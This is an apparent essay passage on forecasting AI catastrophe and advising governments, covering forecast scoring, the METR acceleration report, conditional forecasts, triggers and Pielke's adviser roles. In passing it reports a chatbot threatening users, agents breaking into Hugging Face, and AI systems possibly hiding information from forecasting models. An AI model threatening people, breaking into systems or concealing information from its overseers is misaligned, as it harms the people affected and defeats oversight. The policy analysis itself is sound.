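| The forecast depends on an action nobody takes | If the company releases Heron in full, there is a 2% chance of an attack within a year (the company withholds it) | Similar forecasts about models that companies did release |
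| People react to the forecast | Attackers will get past Heron's refusals within a month (the company strengthens the refusals) | Whether the weakness existed when the forecaster described it |
| The event is very rare | Heron adds one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands | More frequent events that would come first, such as failed attempts |
| Nobody would be left to score it | AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | Some of the steps that would lead to it |

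Warnings that people act on are hard to judge even afterwards. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the programmers had exaggerated. Countries that spent little also had few failures, which supports the view that the programmers exaggerated, but those countries may have benefited from repairs that software suppliers made for everyone.

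Of two forecasts of the probability of human extinction, the lower one will look better whenever people are around to compare them.

### Two advisers and 331 years

Rare events are a problem even if people would survive them and nobody reacts to the forecast. Suppose one adviser thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the second adviser is right (99.9% against 99%). After n such years, the evidence favours the second adviser by a factor of

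(0.999 / 0.99)ⁿ

This factor is only 1.09 after ten years and 2.5 after a century. It reaches 20 to 1 after about 331 years. A catastrophe in the first year would favour the first adviser's forecast by ten to one, but the advice was meant to prevent one. The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same for three centuries, even though AI companies replace their models every few months.

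Suppose the catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and delaying the release by a year would remove that year's risk but do 5 units of harm. The first adviser expects release to do 10 units of harm (1% of 1,000) and recommends delay. The second expects 1 unit (0.1% of 1,000) and recommends release. The expected harm of the two options is equal when the risk is 0.5%.

A chief executive who trusted both advisers equally might average their estimates. The ordinary average is 0.55%, which favours delay. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by large factors. Here that is the square root of the product of the two estimates, about 0.32%, which favours release. The decision would then depend on a choice of averaging method that few people outside statistics would notice.

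### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology).

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to publish model weights because of a 10% risk of extinction must therefore be able to justify the 10%. Someone could reply that people exposed to the risk are owed a justification too, and that a government that allows the release also relies on a contested belief. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is reasonable for products that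 endanger only their buyers but less convincing when most of the danger falls on other people.

They then argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works here.

The first way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn anything from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. They accept that past cases always resemble a new one only to some degree. The resemblance is closer for some smaller AI disasters, since researchers can learn from thousands of real cyberattacks.

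A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

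That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good record is little reason to trust it on rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. Suppose an event with a true probability of one in a million does not happen. The usual scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between forecast and outcome, so the penalty is 0.0001 for the forecaster who stops at 1% and almost nothing for the other. When the forecasts cover both likely and unlikely events, random variation in the scores hides this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score, or about a hundred million under another common scoring rule.

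They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, and combining many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share. The second scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to answer near the top of their range. But a higher figure is correct for some decisions. Someone who cannot choose between 0.1% and 1% should use the average, 0.55%, to calculate the expected harm from a release, because the higher possibility contributes most of that harm.

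One reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast nobody can check. Another reader raised a problem that supports their case. To know how much a policy would reduce the risk, policymakers have to compare it with what would happen without it. For climate change, they can imagine emissions without any policy. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear what "no safety work" would mean.

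The most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states one. In the example, an official who allows the release is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. They can answer that governments should choose policies that make sense whatever the risk is. That works for some choices, but an official who has to approve or forbid a particular release this week may have no such policy to choose.

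Their objection also covers only public policy. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so the objection doesn't apply to a researcher who gives Heron's chief executive an estimate.

### Who benefits from waiting for evidence

If forecasts are unreliable, governments could wait for firmer evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed an AI safety bill and asked for rules based on empirical evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that requiring very strong evidence leads to systematic neglect of some risks and favours the companies that a law would restrict.

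Part of their argument is about how evidence is produced. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about subtle bias in its advice. And a safety record looks good before the first disaster, as the space shuttle's did before Challenger.

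The rest of the argument is about the motives for demanding more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades saying that more research was needed before anyone acted. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also examined an article whose 17 authors wanted highly committal AI policies to meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to AI businesses.

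This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it doesn't show that a particular demand is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suspect that safety researchers owe some of their influence to alarming estimates. Neither suspicion is evidence of how large the risk is, and a government that waits for proof is still treating false alarms as worse than missed dangers.

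Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, as food regulators distinguish banning an ingredient from requiring a nutrition label. They do not ask governments to ban things on thin evidence, and they accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt the second kind of rule sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registering frontier models with the government, requiring outside risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

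Companies might object to the paperwork, or fear that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to take many of these measures, and that reports will lead to stricter laws only if legislators find them persuasive. They call the unnecessary paperwork for companies that register a system practically negligible. It would be too hasty to say the same of some other measures, since a detailed report can also help a company's rivals.

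The two sides partly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and a duty to report incidents would probably qualify. But they disagree with many safety researchers about pauses and bans, which would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the danger is small.

### What forecasters' records show

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most careful attempt to measure expert opinion on extinction. Between June and October 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions alone, then argued in teams for months and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but few changed their minds. In the results, published in 2023, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the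 median superforecaster. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. The superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. But across all the early questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results did not show whose long-term forecast to trust.

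The institute now surveys a standing panel. In spring 2026, assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, AI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

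The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has usually expected faster progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that, on the measurable ones, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported the new central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A few months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his own median for automated coding from late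 2029 to mid-2028.

Legislators who relied on the December model could have concluded that they had five years to write a law, and would have received different advice by spring. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but large revisions in opposite directions within months suggest that forecasters should have given wider ranges from the start.

### The revisions of November 2026

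On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. As quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

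Several forecasters then changed their views. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected many of the revisions, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, described others. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

| Forecaster | Earlier view | View after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI able to take over AI research by about 2030 (median) | 2027 (median), unless companies deliberately slow down |
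| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | About a 4% chance that progress would speed up this much | A runaway acceleration of AI progress in 2027 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year | Had been "seriously wrong"; superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely |

Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board, warned of a material risk that AI would take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones called that timeline an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks, most of whom still thought such dangers were more likely a few years away.

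These revisions do not independently confirm METR's finding, because the forecasters were reacting to the same report and most could not see the evidence behind it. Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that removing the material made METR's work harder to check.

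The evidence that METR could publish has several possible weaknesses. It came mostly from tasks that are easy to grade, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period used for comparison, as METR acknowledged in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Anthropic's Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he put the speed-up at about 1.4 times. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey.

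Data from other companies point to slower progress in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or projections from METR's tests had implied. METR and Naam could both be right if AI is improving faster on neatly defined problems than on messy ones. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

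Thezvi thought the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 was a little below 50%, and that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already been reporting the acceleration.

### Why good predictions about AI progress prove little about catastrophe

To predict a catastrophe, a forecaster has to judge whether someone will build a dangerous system, whether it will have bad aims or be misused, whether its safeguards will hold, and how well people will respond. A record of predicting benchmark scores is evidence only of how well the forecaster can make the first of these judgments.

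Suppose two forecasters both see a 90% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2030. One thinks such a system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 0.1%. Their overall estimates of catastrophe are 18% and 0.09%, a 200-fold difference. Even if both correctly predict every milestone before 2030, no one could tell from those results which of them is right about the risk.

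Near-term accuracy matters if a reassuring forecast depends on slow progress. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely mainly because powerful AI was far away should have become more worried after the mathematics result, but one who thought people would easily control powerful AI would have had no reason to change their estimate.

Forecasts of imminent danger have the advantage that people can soon check at least part of them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to state Anthropic's prediction precisely enough that events could prove it wrong, and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. It also argued that Anthropic should have made intermediate predictions, which would have shown earlier whether the company was on track.

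A single year without superintelligence would still be weaker evidence against short forecasts than many people might expect. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gave about a one in three chance that companies would build superintelligence within a year. Suppose a sceptic gave 1%. If it does not happen, the evidence favours the sceptic by 0.99 to 0.67, or about 1.5 to 1. If both gave the same odds every year, it would take eight such years for the evidence to pass 20 to 1. Thezvi warned that some people would nevertheless treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the whole field was wrong. He compared this with the 2016 US presidential election, when the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

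### Giving advice without a reliable probability

Researchers can give a range and explain it. If the advisers in the earlier example reported "0.1% to 1%, because we disagree about how many people will attempt an attack", the chief executive would see that the range includes the break-even point of 0.5% and would know what information might narrow it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to describe their methods and evidence. A range is less useful if it comes from a poll of people who give no reasons, because nobody can tell which end to take more seriously.

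A **conditional forecast** is an estimate of what will happen if someone takes a certain action. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes basing regulation on such forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models inside a secure system and give them access to each leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would repeatedly estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer carried on. If the estimate passed a set level, the developer would have to pause, and it could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

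Each forecast would be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, the forecast is whether an incident to which a model called GPT-7 substantially contributed will kill at least a million people by June 2029, if OpenAI releases the model before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. The forecasting models would first have to forecast more frequent events accurately, such as release dates, test scores and minor security incidents. Abaluck finds that the best models now forecast about as well as the median public participant in forecasting tests, but worse than superforecasters.

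The proposal would let regulators act before a disaster, but it still has the difficulties described above. Skill at predicting release dates is weak evidence of skill at predicting a million deaths. The most important forecasts could not be scored, because if a high forecast leads to a pause, nobody learns whether it was right. Developers, or the AI systems themselves, might also hide information from the forecasting models. Abaluck wants severe penalties for companies that hide information, but doubts that regulators could entirely prevent AI systems from doing so.

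Officials could also misread a conditional forecast. Suppose Heron is equally likely to turn out well, with a 0.1% risk of disaster, or badly, with a 2% risk, and the company will release it only if late tests show that it turned out well. With reliable tests, a forecaster can correctly say that the risk is 0.1% if the company releases Heron. But if an official then orders the company to release it without the tests, the average risk is 1.05%. Abaluck acknowledges that decision-makers would ideally know how each policy would change the risk, and that his forecasts would show that some action was needed but not which.

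He leaves open how high the level should be, although he thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require action. He suggests using a fixed rule to combine the figures for several dangers, perhaps by taking the largest. But if five independent disasters each had a 2% chance, the largest figure would be 2%, while the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

With **observable triggers**, people agree in advance to take a certain action if they see a certain thing, so no one has to estimate a probability when the time comes. Anthropic's trigger for AI research was the point at which AI doubled the pace of its progress, so that it made two years' worth in one. By then it planned to have much stronger security and to monitor its own AI development closely. In August 2026 it said it had not reached that point. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's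 internal data, and Anthropic later wrote in its stock market filing that it had reached the trigger, according to Rodriguez.

The trigger did force the company to answer a clear question, and it gave outsiders a standard for holding the company accountable. But METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up in test scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a company that wanted to delay could have argued that the speed-up was still below two. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had reached the threshold, and at first it said only that it was evaluating the implications. A better trigger would specify who takes the measurement and what happens if the result is uncertain. It would also come early enough for the company to respond, which means a year ahead if the stronger security it needs takes a year to build.

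In *AI #197*, thezvi reported OpenAI's suggestion that the perplexity of its base models could also help developers pace AI progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that the company has not yet trained to be an assistant. Developers can measure perplexity easily, but it has no direct connection to harm, and it would miss dangerous abilities that a model gains later in training.

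Researchers can also look for **choices that work well across different estimates**. The table uses the earlier example, in which a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units and a year's delay means a loss of 5. It adds the option of extra monitoring, which means a loss of 0.3 units and prevents half of the catastrophes.

| Choice | Expected cost at 0.1% risk | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 | 10 | 100 |
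| Release with extra monitoring | 0.8 | 5.3 | 50.3 |
| Delay for a year | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two advisers could agree on monitoring without first settling their disagreement. It is the best choice at 0.1%, and at 1% it costs only 0.3 more than delay. But if the risk might be 10%, monitoring could cost 45 more than delay, so somebody has to judge whether a 10% risk is likely enough to include that column. The reader who told Narayanan and Kapoor that uncertainty cuts both ways made a similar point, asking whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

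People with very different forecasts can support many precautions, such as keeping records of incidents or being able to withdraw a model quickly, because the burden is small. But advice on a long pause will usually depend on a forecast, because a pause may be essential if the danger is large and would sacrifice a great deal if it is small.

### Whether a target avoids the forecast

A safety target can also rest on a forecast. Testers can find out this month whether more than one attacker in 100 gets past Heron's refusals, without predicting anything. But the company derived that pass mark from a forecast of how many people would attempt an attack and how much Heron would help them. Because the forecast is built into the target, the people who apply the target may mistake it for a measurement.

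Moving the forecast has advantages. Researchers can debate the number of attackers months before a launch, when nobody is waiting for their answer, and then use the same assumption for every model. Critics can dispute the assumption without being accused of blocking a particular product. But the arrangement works only if the company publishes the forecast alongside the target and sets a date for reviewing it. Otherwise Heron's successors could keep passing a test based on years-old beliefs about attackers.

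The company could check part of the forecast as it goes along. Its monitoring is supposed to catch 19 attackers in 20, so staff should detect about two a year if two people attempt an attack, as the company assumed, and about 19 if 20 do. A year of records would probably show which figure was closer, provided the monitoring was as good as the company believed. If staff caught ten people in the first year, the company would know that its pass mark was too lenient.

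The other assumption, that Heron's full help adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of success to each attempt, is much harder to check. With two attempts a year and no safeguards, Heron's help would cause one successful attack every 500 years on average. Researchers can study the separate steps of an attack in a laboratory, but the combined figure will depend on their judgement for as long as the company uses the target.

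## Advising on governance and campaigning for a policy

If a legislature turned Heron's safety target into law, every developer would have to meet a standard based on one company's guesses about attackers. Advice to a government therefore affects many people who had no part in the decision the target was written for.

Suppose a staged attack costs $10,000 (an invented figure). The 300 attacks needed to check Heron's refusals would cost $3 million, which Heron's makers could easily afford and a university laboratory with a similar model could not. Researchers who have only worked at large companies might not think of this.

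A government also has aims that safety researchers don't study. Identity checks would make Heron harder to misuse, but they would create a record of who asks about diseases. Strict rules might drive a laboratory abroad or take inspectors away from hospitals. Mistakes in law also last longer, because a legislature may take years to change a rule that a company could change in a week.

A government that takes a researcher's advice will force people to obey, while a chief executive who takes it is using authority that the company already has. Philosophers such as Walzer and Estlund deny that expertise alone can justify that force. American agencies deal with part of this problem by generally having to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final rule. A researcher who comments can expect opponents to read and answer the advice, which rarely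 happens to a memo inside a company.

### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished several roles for advisers. The table applies these roles to the bill that would write Heron's target into law.

| Role | What the expert does | What a legislator might hear about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of the decision | Nothing, though the legislator can read the published papers |
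| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions from the decision-maker | Checking the pass mark takes about 300 staged attacks |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to one option | Vote for the bill |
| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the choice | How the bill compares with licensed auditors, compulsory incident reports and no new law |

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later series of posts, Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, since whoever pays for research expects some use from it. He compares the honest broker to a travel website that shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. He thinks committees make the best arbiters and brokers, because one person rarely knows everything relevant or sees an issue from every side.

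In the closing chapter of his book, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a "noble role" in a democracy. He objects to "stealth issue advocates", who campaign for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A researcher who wants Heron banned and testifies that "the science shows Heron is unsafe" would be one, because "unsafe" depends on how much risk people should accept, and the researcher has presented that judgement as a finding.

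An example with invented numbers shows what the legislator loses. Suppose one in five models like Heron is dangerous. A careful tester reports danger for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a report of danger means a 69% chance that the model is dangerous:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

Suppose a tester who wants a ban reports danger for 95% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones. A report of danger from this tester then means only a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. A legislator who knows the tester wants a ban can allow for that, but one who thinks the tester is neutral will overestimate that chance almost threefold.

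Scientists can advocate a policy by stealth without noticing, according to *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement*, a climate researcher's blog post. People who have not thought about how their values affect their reasoning may not realise that their public statements favour a policy. That makes stealth advocacy hard to prove. Because of inductive risk, even a science arbiter's answer contains some value judgements, so finding them does not prove stealth. The better test is whether the expert would tell the legislator about those judgements if asked.

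### Criticisms of the scheme

Pielke contrasts two kinds of decision. If a tornado is approaching a hall full of people, they all want to survive, and facts about its path will settle what to do. If the same people are deciding whether to permit abortion, no new fact will make them agree. He thinks scientists cause trouble when they treat the second kind of decision as if facts could settle it.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, objected in American Scientist (2008) that the line between the two kinds moves as knowledge grows. People treated burning coal as a matter of taste until they learned that its effect on the climate endangered others. AI may be going through a similar change. Some researchers describe it as an approaching tornado, others doubt the danger is real, and their audience disagrees about how much progress to give up for protection.

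Jasanoff also denied that offering more options always serves the public. In 1984 a British committee chaired by Mary Warnock recommended allowing research on human embryos only up to 14 days old. This narrowed the options and calmed a dispute that more options might have prolonged. But the government had appointed the committee to make recommendations, and Parliament decided whether to adopt them. Neither justification applies to a researcher who narrows a legislator's options without telling them.

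She also objected that gathering facts already involves values, so the public should have some influence over it. She wanted advisers to be honest brokers of scientific alternatives, who reveal the limits of what they know. The travel website has a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which hotels appear first. Likewise, a broker who lists four policies for AI has decided to leave out others.

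Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, recommends a role that Pielke's table lacks. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought all analysis serves somebody's interests, and wanted analysts to admit whose side they were on and then help opponents find something they could both accept. Dotson's example is a Massachusetts institute that helps firms replace toxic chemicals. The firms pay fees for using the chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find affordable substitutes without first proving how dangerous each chemical is. Dotson accepts that this usually produces small improvements. The role would suit gradually fixing safety frameworks better than deciding whether to stop training a dangerous model.

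### What commenters give American regulators

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tried to apply Pielke's roles to AI policy. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited.

Earlier researchers had warned that businesses could gain control over regulators by swamping them with technical information. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. About 42% of research citations were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. Just over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work,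 but 38 of them accounted for more than half of all such citations.

Tran and colleagues read these differences as signs of whether commenters were trying to widen or narrow the choice of policies. This inference is weak because they did not record which policies each comment supported, and an advocate can cite a hundred papers in favour of one policy. The results are better evidence about businesses that call for "evidence-based" rules. In their written comments, those businesses supply less evidence than most of the organisations they argue with, although they can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony.

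### Three bodies that held back

Governments have set up committees of the kind Pielke prefers, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations founded in 1988. The IPCC must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses among them for expertise and for balance between regions and disciplines. These experts reach agreement by discussion and never vote. Where they cannot agree, they can set out the rival interpretations or express their uncertainty in fixed terms such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%. Governments approve the summary line by line.

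The rule allows strong statements. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030. The IPCC did not tell governments to choose 1.5°C, but campaigners soon turned the finding into a slogan about having 12 years left.

Because of this restraint, governments with opposed interests negotiate from the same account of the science. The IPCC pays for it in time, having completed six full assessments in 37 years, and in control over its own summaries. In 2014 governments removed charts from one summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts stayed in the full report. Restraint did not protect the IPCC from suspicion either. Pielke accused it of stealth advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice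 Be Disinterested?*

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern AI, chaired both editions, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second, published in February 2026. Like the IPCC's reports, it makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose useless measures and those that wait may act too late. The report leaves governments to resolve this dilemma.

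People who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction can work on such a document together, and some 30 countries nominated advisers for the first edition. But a minister who has to vote on a bill next week can learn from it only what is known about each danger, not which measure to prefer. Bommasani considers the document the best summary of evidence available for AI policy. He points out that it can only report existing agreement, and he wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to help researchers agree on more. He admits that the conference depends heavily on industry money, which would make its neutrality hard to defend.

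The rule applies to the report but not to its chair, Bengio, who also backed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, described below. In Pielke's terms, he is an honest broker as chair and an issue advocate when he campaigns. The report has many contributors, which limits how far one person's views could shape the text, but a government that disliked the findings could use his campaigning as a reason to ignore them.

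In September 2024, California Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked three academic leaders for a report on how the state should govern AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no side on any bill but offered eight principles. It recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protections, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harm. It also advised the state to choose the threshold at which each rule applies based on that rule's purpose, and to revise thresholds as the technology changes.

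A legislator can do more with policy recommendations than with a summary of evidence. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It does not require independent audits, although the experts who advised the state had called third-party evaluation a key instrument. They had not backed a bill, so nobody could say the legislature had rejected their plan.

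The principles still narrow the choice, since a legislator who follows them will make companies disclose more and is unlikely to ban a model or leave the industry alone. But some are too general to settle a dispute. Nearly everyone agrees that policy should balance benefits against material risks, and they disagree about where the balance lies. Experts' own interests matter more when their advice goes beyond the evidence. Fei-Fei Li, one of the three leaders, had co-founded the AI company World Labs. Casper and colleagues listed World Labs among the business ties left undisclosed in an earlier article on AI policy, because readers who knew of those ties might have judged the article's recommendations differently.

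### Researchers as campaigners in 2026

AI researchers were among the more than 30,000 signatories of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the argument over the letter exposed a split between people worried about AI's present effects on society and those worried about more powerful future systems. The statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. SiliconANGLE (2025) counted two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among its many prominent signatories.

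In July 2026 company employees led the appeal. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" launched on 28 July, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The letter asked the US government to support international work on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day 1,224 people had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. Some of the others may have disagreed with the letter, and some may never have seen it.

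The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that the world needed a plan for one. The campaign is hard to fit into Pielke's scheme. The signatories were promoting one policy, as issue advocates do, but it would give governments an option they lacked, as honest brokers try to do.

The government already had cruder ways to intervene. Fortune (2026) noted that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models while publishing few rules. Anthropic had to suspend two new models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages. Researchers who ask for carefully designed tools may therefore be offering an alternative to improvised ones.

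Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to take the first of these steps. The same month, 22 researchers warned in a paper that progress could become uncontrollable within a few years. According to Exame, they tentatively estimated that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Reuters reported on video testimonies from researchers. Readers can check the reasoning in a paper, but from a signature or testimony they mainly learn what an insider believes, which is still useful when the evidence is inside the companies.

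Some elected officials took up the appeal. In a statement released through the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But they asked the companies to act, while the companies' employees had asked the government to. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, as one OpenAI signatory pointed out, so lawmakers would probably have to do more than encourage them.

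### Critics of the appeals

thezvi, who supports the July letter, says opponents dismissed it as a bid for profit, a delusion or a step towards international tyranny. The suspicion about profit has some basis. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and both could gain from an agreement that kept every company in its present position. A slowdown would also save them money they must now spend to keep up with each other.

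The details of a company's proposal are a better guide to its motives than its general call for regulation. A limit on the most advanced models would affect the leading companies first, and would hurt them more than a company whose models were years behind. Outside evaluators burden the company that admits them. A limit that applied only to newcomers would be much more suspicious. Even a self-interested company could be right about the danger, so its motive matters most to someone who cannot check the claim.

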